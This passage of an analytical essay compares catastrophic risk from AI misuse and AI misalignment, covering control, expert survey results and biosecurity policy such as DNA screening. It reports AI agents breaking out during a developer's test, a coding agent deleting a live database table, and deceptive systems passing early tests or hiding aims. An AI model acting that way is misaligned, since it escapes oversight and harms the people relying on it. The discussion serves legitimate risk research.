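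3. They do it in time. This means comparing how long repairs take with how long it takes the developer to release a substantially more capable model.

4. Somebody with power over developers can recognise good alignment. Researchers could give corporate buyers or government inspectors two models, one with a planted fault, and see whether they choose the sound one and whether they would pay more or wait longer for it.

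5. Developers sacrifice more to fix misalignment than to prevent misuse. The sacrifices include delayed releases, lost sales and the time of senior engineers. A developer that regularly turned away honest biologists to prevent an attack, but released models with known alignment faults, would be doing the opposite of what the argument predicts.

6. There is a long interval in which AI gives criminals dangerous uplift (a greater ability to do harm) but cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. Trials can measure how much a model helps untrained people with the steps of an attack, and separate tests can measure how well the same model escapes monitoring and carries out long plans alone.

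7. Police, biosecurity regimes and trust-and-safety teams leave more misuse risk than developers leave misalignment risk. Otherwise misalignment is the larger risk left, even if the argument is right about what motivates developers.

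## Views that reject the ranking

Both arguments assume that institutions will handle one risk well enough that the other will be larger. Some writers think that ordinary institutions can handle both. Others think that the two risks overlap, or that reducing one can increase the other. A third group points out that the institutions that prevent misuse offer little protection against the people who run them.

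### Ordinary institutions for both risks

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society can manage AI much as it has managed earlier general-purpose technologies. They expect AI to keep getting more capable but think its effects depend on how people deploy it, which gives companies and regulators many chances to limit the harm.

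Narayanan and Kapoor expect that in many cases market forces will give companies enough reason to prevent accidents, with safety regulation filling the gaps. Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and has the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these commercial results. They admit that social media turned out differently. A crash can be traced to a faulty car fairly easily, but researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do, so the companies had less reason to change them. Some uses of AI will resemble cars in this respect and others social media.

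They put little trust in the model itself to prevent misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is marketing a product or trying to steal passwords, so it risks either refusing an honest customer or helping a thief. They would therefore put the main defenses where the attack arrives, using email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff training. To guard against bioweapons, they would screen purchases of the materials. They also want defenders to have powerful models, because a model that refuses to look for software flaws can't help the people who would fix them.

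Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of the same defenses to work against misaligned AI, since a well-protected power grid is harder to attack whoever the attacker is. They also doubt that a catastrophically misaligned system would reach the point of attacking, because organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owner would switch it off and its makers would redesign it. A deceptive system might deliberately pass the early tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining the system's internals and using other AI systems to detect deception.

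Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that further research could show the risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. But a speculative risk can still be large, and before those measurements, anyone comparing YR4 with other dangers had to use the 2 percent estimate. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a rebuttal from the AI Futures Project, rejects putting risks in a "speculative" category and then giving them low priority.

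Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to calculating residual risk at all. They consider the probabilities little more than personal guesses, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model of how an AI catastrophe would happen. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats such figures as measurements, but a government still has to compare the risks to divide its money and attention among them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them too. They think that, if their view of AI is right, inequality, the concentration of power and the decline of democracy matter far more than catastrophic misuse or catastrophic misalignment.

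### How Narayanan and Kapoor changed their view

In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the case for safety in stronger terms. That case depended mainly on control, which means limiting an AI system from outside, for example by monitoring it and restricting its access to other computers. The guide said that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

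The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) clarifies the argument about misuse in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had accepted the same writers' claim that AI would change the economy slowly, but he was much more worried than they were about its dangers. The paper answers that the speed of economic change and the danger from misuse depend on different things. Businesses adopt AI slowly because they have to reorganise their work around it, which attackers don't have to do. The harm attackers can do depends on whether a new ability helps them more than it helps defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

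They conceded that society had not prepared well, that the US government's record on strengthening these defenses was "underwhelming", and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. They also thought that restricting access to the best models would buy a few months at most, because open-weight models were not far behind. Their optimism about misuse therefore depends on investment that governments have mostly not made yet.

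The larger revision came in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and had paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing AI, as opposed to deploying it widely.

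The last of these admissions weakens their original argument most. They had expected organisations to reject unreliable systems before trusting them with important work, but an agent that breaks out during a developer's own tests can do damage before any customer can reject it.

They still think that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they no longer treat control as easy. They say it will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it, and they want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. They also say the incident partly supports their view, because the agents' misbehavior became public while the agents were still bad at hiding what they did and far from causing serious harm. This fits Shah's forecast that small failures would come before large ones.

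Narayanan and Kapoor's revised view separates misalignment from misuse more clearly than their original view did. Companies need better control over their own agents, but neither control nor alignment stops malicious users, so society needs other defenses against them. This narrows the original question to whether companies will improve control faster than governments improve those other defenses. They recommend both and don't predict which will lag.

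### Disasters with more than one cause

In Grace's example, a businessman named Bob buys an AI system despite suspecting where such systems will lead. She compares him to business owners who use petrol vehicles while sincerely believing that climate change will be a catastrophe in hundreds of years. The legislators who left the choice to Bob may also have caused the eventual AI takeover by accident. Grace thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, so the usual categories shouldn't ignore it as a rare exception.

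The best reply is that the categories are still useful for deciding what to do. If Bob's system had wanted what he wanted, it would have left its gains under his control. If the law had stopped people like Bob from buying such systems, they would never have gathered the resources. Either measure would have been enough, and different people would carry them out: engineers would work on the first and legislators on the second. (Solving alignment alone might make Bob even keener to buy, since the system would serve him better. Humans would then keep the wealth, but Bob's gains could still come at other people's expense.)

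This reply also suggests a way to rank the risks without deciding where mixed cases belong. With the earlier invented figures of 2 percent for pure misuse, 1 percent for pure misalignment and 2 percent for mixed cases, solving misuse would remove 4 percentage points of risk and solving misalignment would remove 3. The mixed cases add the same amount to both totals, so they cannot change the order. The method fails when solving one of the two problems would not prevent a mixed case. For example, if police arrest a criminal whom a misaligned system has recruited, the system may recruit another.

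In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. People currently use AI as a tool, but as systems become more independent, misuse will increasingly mean telling an AI agent to carry out a harmful task on its own. Once instructed, the agent may behave just as a misaligned one would.

Ngo points out that much of the technical work is also the same. A developer can use many of the same tools to monitor its users and its models. Looking for a model that is waiting to turn against its developer resembles looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave completely differently. An AI system that sends another a secret message to make it misbehave is doing much the same thing as a person who words a request to get round a model's safeguards.

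Ngo proposes replacing the two categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. Examples include terrorist groups and lawbreaking companies. The humans or the AIs may be in charge, or nobody may know which, and Ngo thinks this usually doesn't matter. He would instead divide coalitions by size. People who fear small coalitions worry about AI spreading too widely, while those who fear large ones worry about too few people controlling it.

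This is a good way to think about detecting and containing an attack that has already started. A bank whose computers are under attack needs to block the intruder before finding out who sent it. But who wanted the harm matters before an attack, because customers report misalignment and hide misuse. It also matters afterwards, because arresting the humans may end a plot they lead but would do much less if the AI leads it and can find other helpers.

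The definition also leaves out some catastrophes. Bob's system might acquire its resources through legal business, and a cult that wants to kill everyone may have no interest in power. Ngo's coalitions therefore cover only part of each risk, and the remaining parts still have to be compared separately.

### When alignment makes misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a possible dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI superior to humans at virtually every intellectual task. A misaligned AGI may take power from humanity, while an aligned one may give the people who control it enough power to do the same.

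They think there may be ways out of the dilemma. An AGI aligned with a small group could harm everyone else, but one aligned with all beings whose interests matter morally would leave nobody out. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not aligned enough to carry out a long criminal plan. Some misaligned systems might also be less dangerous, particularly if their goals were limited in time and space. The goal "have fun tonight" gives a system much less reason to acquire power than the goal "maximize pleasure" does.

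In practice, though, they expect a tradeoff, because a criminal needs an AI system that reliably does what he wants, and many alignment methods aim to make a model do what somebody wants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This can make the model more helpful and honest, which also makes it more useful to a criminal. Developers add harmlessness training to counter this, but users keep finding ways around it.

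People who can alter the model pose a greater danger. They can use the same training to replace its good behavior with bad, and so can anyone who steals the model or downloads an open-weight one. Constitutional AI, for example, is a training method in which a model provides the feedback instead of people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite the researchers who introduced it, who acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Many safety researchers also want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from humans, but a dictator who gained control of a corrigible system could "correct" it into serving him.

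If this is right, the two residual risks cannot be estimated separately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without further alignment work the residual risk is 10 percent from misalignment and 2 percent from misuse, and that the work cuts the first to 2 percent but raises the second to 3. Misuse is then the larger risk, but the work was clearly worth doing because the two figures add up to 5 percent instead of 12. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't estimate the actual size of this tradeoff. They examined only a few methods and call their conclusion "necessarily speculative".

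They also identify measures that need not involve a tradeoff. Research on robustness tries to keep a model's behavior stable when users make unusual or deceptive requests. Outside assessments before release, clearer liability and less reckless competition between developers could reduce both risks. But they think social measures generally have more influence on misuse than on a sudden AI takeover, because society can do little to constrain a sufficiently powerful system once it is trying to disempower humanity. This partly supports the claim that institutions will remove more of the risk from misuse than from misalignment, at least where the misuser is weaker than the institutions.

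### Misuse by people already in power

Buck Shlegeris divides misuse into two problems. AI could let weak groups, such as terrorists, cause far more harm than they can now, in areas where defenders don't gain as much. It could also give people who are already powerful, such as a president or the head of an AI company, much more power over everyone else.

Shlegeris thinks that the second problem is more serious and that most work on misuse addresses only the first. A developer can train its model to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon, or remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. Neither measure prevents the developer's chief executive from using the company's models to take power. Computer security keeps out thieves, but it is not designed to stop someone with full authority to use the system. Shlegeris favors transparency, which would make a small conspiracy harder to hide,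 and stronger safeguards against insiders.

A model's refusals may also give a little protection against misuse by powerful people. An executive plotting a coup would need a version without harmlessness training, because the ordinary version would not help. The company could require several people to approve any use of that version. But this protection depends on the company continuing to enforce its rules, and a government could take over the company. The protection would also do little to stop a government from using AI for ordinary police work against dissidents.

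Obedient AI could also remove an older safeguard against coups. Plotters have traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. The more of the work of soldiers and officials AI can do, the fewer people a plotter has to persuade. Successfully aligning AI with its operators would increase this risk, which is the tradeoff that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

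Dividing misuse this way can reverse the ranking. In the invented example below, misuse and misalignment both start at 10 percent, but institutions are much better at stopping outsiders than at stopping people in power.

| | Risk without a response | Share removed | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | 6% | 80% | 1.2% |
| Misuse by people in power | 4% | 25% | 3% |
| All misuse | 10% | 58% | 4.2% |
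| Misalignment | 10% | 70% | 3% |

Misuse is the larger residual risk here, at 4.2 percent. Someone who considered only terrorism and applied the 80 percent to all misuse would get 2 percent and conclude that misalignment was larger. The original question therefore still applies under Shlegeris's distinction, but answering it requires separate estimates for the two kinds of misuse.

It also complicates the choice of response. Restricting the best models to a few trusted organisations makes them harder for terrorists to obtain, but it gives those organisations more power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) treats control of humanity by AI and by a small group of unelected humans as comparably bad, so it prefers narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. Ngo makes a related point about biological weapons. Publishing a model's weights could help terrorists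 make them, but it could also help people defend against states that make them. States have probably built most of the worst ones, and a state with such a program will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

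## How much future response a forecast should assume

An estimate of residual risk includes a guess about what people will do, and that guess may tend to be too pessimistic. In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avert a disaster they can see coming. He called this sleepwalk bias. Karl Marx, for example, thought the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution. Later forecasters expected the world to run out of resources, or expected computers to break down on January 1, 2000, because many of them stored years as two digits. Schubert thought that most of these disasters could have happened if nobody had acted, but people did act, and the forecasters had not allowed for that.

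If AI forecasters also underestimate how well people will respond to risks, misuse and misalignment are both smaller risks than they think. Correcting this mistake would change which risk they consider larger only if people will respond much better to one than to the other.

### Warnings and predictions

Schubert gave two causes for the bias. Extending a trend takes less thought than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless someone acts. An engineer who says that a dam is going to burst can be giving a good warning, but her statement is a bad prediction if she fully expects the owner to repair the dam.

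She also has a reason to leave the difference unclear. People expect owners to repair their dams, so few will worry if she says that this one will burst unless someone repairs it. More will worry if she says that it will burst, and if the owner is one of them, he will probably repair it and her forecast will be wrong. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes the same dilemma among climate scientists. The worst forecasts probably won't come true, largely because they frightened governments into cutting emissions. But scientists fear that a forecast which allowed for those cuts would no longer alarm governments into making them.

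A reader of Unfolding Atlas replied that a forecast can influence events and still be accurate. Suppose that the risk of a flood is 30 percent if officials expect no flood, and that every percentage point in the published forecast prompts enough work on the dikes to reduce the risk by half a point. If the published forecast is *p* percent, then

actual risk = 30 − *p*/2

Suppose a forecast of 30 percent leads people to reduce the risk to 15 percent, while a forecast of 10 percent leaves it at 25 percent. If a forecast of 20 percent leaves the risk at 20 percent, that forecast is accurate even after people react to it. At least one accurate forecast always exists if the risk changes continuously with the forecast, but finding it is hard because the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react.

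Unfolding Atlas recommends conditional forecasts instead, such as a 10 percent risk if governments do nothing and 2 percent if they regulate. These would also show how much of the disagreement about AI comes from people assuming different responses without saying so. When a forecast doesn't state what response it assumes, a reader may correct for sleepwalk bias in an estimate that already allows for people's responses, as Shah's 2019 estimate did.

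### Disasters that people saw coming

Schubert thought the bias was one reason to be less pessimistic, but that other reasons might outweigh it. He allowed that people who study existential risk might have already corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected. He also warned that optimism can be self-defeating too, if it persuades people to stop working on the danger.

The cartoonist Scott Adams went further, proposing as a law that humanity avoids any slow-moving disaster it can see coming. His examples included the famine forecast by Thomas Malthus, nuclear war and the exhaustion of the world's oil. People who discussed Schubert's argument found problems with these examples. Malthus's forecast was a warning, since he said population would outrun food only if nothing checked its growth. The Cold War ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, which surprised almost everyone, so it is a poor example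 of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it. Some feared disasters may never have been coming, in which case their absence is not evidence of how well people respond.

People have also foreseen many disasters and failed to prevent them. Examples raised in the discussion include the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries, the genocide of Native Americans and the loss of North America's chestnut trees. Climate change is a mixed case, since warnings have led to much investment in clean energy but have not stopped the damage.

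Exchanging examples cannot settle the question, because each side chooses the ones that support its view. One participant suggested checking what happened after a representative sample of past warnings, but thought this would be hard. Even a good sample could not include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

Schubert later recommended estimating the response to each risk separately, which matters especially when comparing two risks. He guessed that people expect roughly the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere, when it actually varies a great deal depending on whether people notice the danger in time and can do anything about it.

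### Warning, agreement and time

Suppose a forecaster puts the residual risk at 6 percent for misuse and 4 percent for misalignment, then learns that she has underestimated how much people will respond. If the extra response halves both risks, they fall to 3 and 2 percent, and misuse is still the larger risk. If it halves misuse risk but reduces misalignment risk by only a tenth, misalignment becomes the larger risk, at 3.6 percent versus 3 percent. People are more likely to respond well to a danger when they have clear warning, agree about it, and have time to act.

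Warnings of misuse are already common. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate AI risks and explain their ratings. One expert, who tests AI systems by playing the attacker, reported that AI tools were making it easier to get into cybercrime. Governments also know what a nerve agent or a pandemic can do, whether or not AI helped create it. But they may get no warning of a particular attack, because the plotters will hide it.

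Shah expects misalignment to give warning as well, through small failures before large ones. But a system that hid its aims might give no warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a scenario from the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which training can select such systems because they appear to be good at their tasks.

Members of the expert panel disagreed about whether misalignment would give visible warning. One cited a story about a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database, and imagined the same thing happening to an aviation authority's passenger records. Another expected many narrow systems, each with a small misalignment that does visible damage. A third saw good reasons to expect that misalignment would "remain undetected during the first critical period". If the third is right that capable systems can hide their aims, misuse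 gives more warning than misalignment, but otherwise there may be little difference between them.

People agree more about the danger of misuse than of misalignment. Almost nobody defends terrorists, but experts still dispute whether an AI system can have goals of its own. One member of the panel thought that any harm would come from human values imprinted on the model. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about the chance of catastrophe from misalignment than from risks with a historical record, such as cybercrime. But people who agree about a danger can still disagree about how to respond. People who fear engineered pandemics disagree about whether to restrict open-weight models, and governments that condemn terrorists' weapons also build weapons themselves. Disagreement about misalignment might also end quickly after an obvious failure, because both the developer and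 its customers would want the fault fixed.

It is harder to say which risk leaves more time. Institutions that fight misuse have a head start because they already exist. But some of their chances to act come only once, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. A developer can withdraw a misaligned model in a day if the developer still controls it and customers can manage without it. One expert feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of AI agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. Another thought that people might contain misalignment before AI systems began to improve themselves, but that much of the reduction in risk would come from slowing AI progress, which creates more time.

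Sleepwalk bias therefore gives a modest reason to reduce estimates of misuse risk more than estimates of misalignment risk. This reason applies only to misusers whom governments want to stop, and it is much weaker if misaligned systems fail visibly first.

### What 272 experts expected

The survey by Saeri and colleagues also produced the kind of conditional forecasts that Unfolding Atlas recommends. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Experts from 37 countries answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

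The survey covered 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they said they knew about. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or vast damage to society, such as the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, so a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

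Experts rated every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for the risks most relevant here. The last column is calculated from the other two.

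| | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The 17 percent figure for misalignment is calculated from the study's statement that mitigations reduced it by 8 points to 9 percent. Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five still had more than a 10 percent chance, and none fell below 5 percent.

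Weapons and cyberattacks are the closest match to misuse. They exceed misalignment in both scenarios, at 21 percent versus 17 in the first and 12 percent versus 9 in the second. The experts expected mitigations to remove 43 percent of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks and 47 percent of the risk from misalignment. That difference may be due to rounding in the published figures, which are consistent with 40 to 45 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 44 to 50 percent for misalignment. So the experts, on average, did not expect further effort to work much better against misuse than against misalignment.

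The order is also uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks under business as usual runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent, which includes the estimate for misalignment. The two estimates also came from partly different people, since 84 experts said they knew about weapons and cyberattacks and 125 about misalignment. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list, 26.8 percent picked weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. Misalignment was not among the five most common choices.

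Business as usual already includes the police, biosecurity regimes and trust-and-safety teams that existed in 2025, along with developers' ordinary work on their products. The experts therefore thought that existing institutions left at least as much catastrophic risk from weapons and cyberattacks as from misalignment. This is evidence against the claim that those institutions have already made misalignment the larger risk, but they could still do so later.

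The experts in the study were not asked how likely each scenario was, and the ranking of the risks can depend on those likelihoods. If governments and companies make pragmatic efforts against misuse but none against misalignment, misalignment becomes the larger risk, at 17 percent compared with 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. A 50 percent chance of such efforts against misuse would lower the risk from weapons and cyberattacks to 16.5 percent, still just below misalignment. But if efforts against misalignment were also 50 percent likely, the misalignment risk would fall to 13 percent, and efforts against misuse would have to be almost 90 percent likely for misalignment to rank first. These calculations assume that work on one risk doesn't change the other.

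MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* expresses doubt that competing developers will do enough voluntarily, a concern that applies to both risks.

### How far to trust the figures

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of pragmatic mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The written comments suggest that the experts did. For misalignment, one expert imagined slower AI progress and rules that force developers to adopt basic security. For cyberattacks, another imagined giving attackers and defenders the same AI tools and rebuilding better after an attack. Comparing the reductions of 43 and 47 percent may therefore mean comparing a strict policy with a lenient one.

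The category of weapons and cyberattacks also covers more than the misuse that police can prevent, because it includes states' autonomous weapons programmes as well as lone criminals with an ordinary chatbot. Removing state weapons would lower the category's risk estimate, perhaps by enough to put misalignment first. Removing the routine cost of cybercrime might do the same. One expert took the threshold for catastrophe to be $20 billion a year ($100 billion over five years) and thought that AI-assisted cyberattacks already exceeded it. An expert who reasons this way can report a high chance of catastrophe without expecting any single disaster.

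Other categories include both risks. "Dangerous capabilities", which has the highest figure in the table, covers harm from an AI system's abilities whether a criminal or a misaligned system uses them. Most of it could count as either misuse or misalignment, and its 21.5 percent cannot simply be added to another row because the categories overlap. "Power centralization" covers part of Shlegeris's worry that AI will strengthen people who are already powerful. Experts expected mitigations to remove a smaller share of it than of any other category, which fits his view that most work on misuse does little about such people. But the category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it is only a rough guide.

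The threshold makes the study even less useful for comparing extinction risks. The top level of harm groups a million deaths with human extinction, and the averages don't show how much of each risk is extinction. The five-year horizon also limits the comparison, because many of the worst fears about misalignment concern more capable systems that may come later.

The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparisons between them. Experts on a danger tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and experts who agree to answer a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 percent, though partly because the tournaments used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. Axios reported the survey alongside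 news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the experts had finished answering eight months before the breach and could not take it into account.

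## What biosecurity and counterterrorism can absorb

A group that wanted to kill a million people with a disease would need a dangerous organism, the skill and equipment to work with it, and enough secrecy to finish. Governments have made each of these harder. A treaty forbids countries to make biological weapons, rules limit who may keep the most dangerous pathogens, and many suppliers of synthetic DNA check what their customers order. Police and intelligence services look for plots, and public-health agencies try to contain any outbreak that still occurs.

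Most of these defenses are older than chatbots. People who say that institutions will absorb AI misuse expect them to keep stopping attackers, even though attackers now have much better advice. Biological weapons are the hardest test of that claim because few other weapons within reach of a small group could cause a catastrophe.

### Treaties and access rules

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Fakti.bg's *The New Danger* puts its membership at 189 states and names Egypt, Syria and Israel among those that have not signed or ratified it. The convention binds governments, which must outlaw such weapons at home, so it applies to terrorists only through national criminal law.

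The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and does little to stop a state that has decided to cheat. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a yearly progress report from the UK government, states that Britain recently presented the treaty's members with findings of repeated Russian violations. The June issue of the newsletter Pandora Report (2026) describes Russia modernizing its program, including a new high-containment laboratory at a military virology site.

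Access rules deal with theft and careless handling. Under the US Select Agent Program, any laboratory that keeps a listed pathogen or toxin must register with the government and secure the material, and its staff must pass an FBI background check. The program is backed by criminal penalties and covers both private and public laboratories. Congress strengthened it after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory. Access rules offer less protection against people who are already authorized to handle the material.

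Enforcement also has gaps. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, and that the authorities have found unlicensed laboratories only by accident. Denmark regulates techniques as well as materials. Sørensen's *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* describes a law that requires researchers who develop certain techniques with both peaceful and harmful uses to ask the authorities whether they need a license.

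An attacker might avoid access rules by building a pathogen instead of stealing one. In 2018, Canadian scientists who wanted a safer smallpox vaccine reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that most people thought extinct, from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Screening DNA orders is meant to stop an attacker from doing the same.

### DNA screening in the United States, Europe and Britain

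A supplier that screens orders compares each one with a database of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is before filling, delaying or refusing it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls suppliers one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make a dangerous organism and being able to make one. Many large companies screen voluntarily, but not all do.

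*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the US government first published voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, records that an executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the requirement. The replacement was published on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late.

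*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the new rules. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, run orders through software that NIST has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must not run any job that approved software has not authorized. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

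The US policy on screening synthetic DNA doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it can undercut competitors that do. A future president can also change the policy, and NIST has to do its part only if it has the money. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but wasn't sure that NIST would get the funds. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't apply outside the US or cover machines that laboratories already own.

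Congress could extend the rules to every supplier. Bills to require screening are before both chambers, with support from both parties, and major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), a call for mandatory screening from June of that year, drew signatures from scientists and former White House officials. According to ChinaTalk, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported it too. (The cost of screening falls mostly on DNA suppliers, which makes it an easy rule for an AI company to support.)

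In the European Union, screening rules are still a proposal. The draft European Biotech Act dates from December 16, 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and its annex lists sensitive technologies and synthetic sequences that would come under control. The EESC (2026), which advises EU lawmakers, wants to go further and license buyers of the most worrying products, much as governments control the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* reports progress in mid-2026 on a separate companion law, which covers genetically modified microbes and the processing of organs, but the European Parliament had yet to take a position on that law.

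Britain's October 2024 screening guidance asks suppliers to screen DNA orders but does not require them to. The government's list of its main biosecurity achievements for the year to July 2026 includes safeguards for genetic data and a new pandemic strategy, but no binding rule on DNA orders.

Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that national rules could also affect screening abroad. A foreign supplier that wants American customers has to meet American requirements, and may find it simplest to screen everyone. This effect would be much stronger under a law covering the whole US market than under the November policy, which a supplier can ignore if it gives up customers with federal grants. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk.

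### Finding plots and containing outbreaks

Police and intelligence services target plotters rather than materials, and criminal law lets them make arrests before an attack. Sørensen takes the term "operative pressure" from Denmark's national assessment of biological threats. The term means making materials, equipment and expertise so hard to obtain that plotters have to work in secret and in poor conditions. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that later used sarin, had to interrupt its biological program repeatedly and destroy its own equipment because it feared a police raid.

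A group that needs microbiologists, engineers and a building is much easier to notice than one person with a laptop, so the police lose some of their advantage if AI replaces accomplices. American intelligence is also less well organized for this task than it was, because Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, dismantled the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, according to the Pandora Report.

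Nobody knows how much credit the police deserve for the rarity of biological attacks. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, finds "no good explanation" for the near absence of such attacks by armies or terrorists. To the participants, technical barriers seemed low and deterrence seemed weak. Attackers may expect bombs or chemicals to work better, or the taboo against using disease as a weapon may be stronger than people assume.

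The last defense is to detect an outbreak and limit the damage. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations legally require governments to report serious outbreaks, but the organization cannot enforce this. Countries vary widely in their capacity to respond. Britain now gives 14 government departments and agencies live information about biological threats, and has tried genetic sequencing of patient samples to spot unfamiliar pathogens sooner. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, warns that public-health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

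Delay matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. Britain aims to be able to develop a vaccine within 100 days. If 100 people were infected at the start and the number doubled every week, about two million would be infected by the hundredth day, before anyone had distributed a dose. Isolation, masks and existing drugs would slow the spread, so the real figure should be lower. But if the disease were lethal enough, a million people could still die before a vaccine arrived, even if it arrived on schedule.

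Unlike the other defenses, public-health response works the same way whoever started the outbreak, which is why Gronvall would put more resources into vaccines and hospitals. Better response therefore changes the ranking of misuse and misalignment less than better police work does.

### Why better advice might change little

The argument that biosecurity and counterterrorism can absorb the added risk from AI is that AI supplies knowledge, while an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A chatbot can explain a laboratory procedure, but it can't provide a restricted pathogen or the manual skill to work with it. If governments control these other requirements, better knowledge won't help an attacker much.

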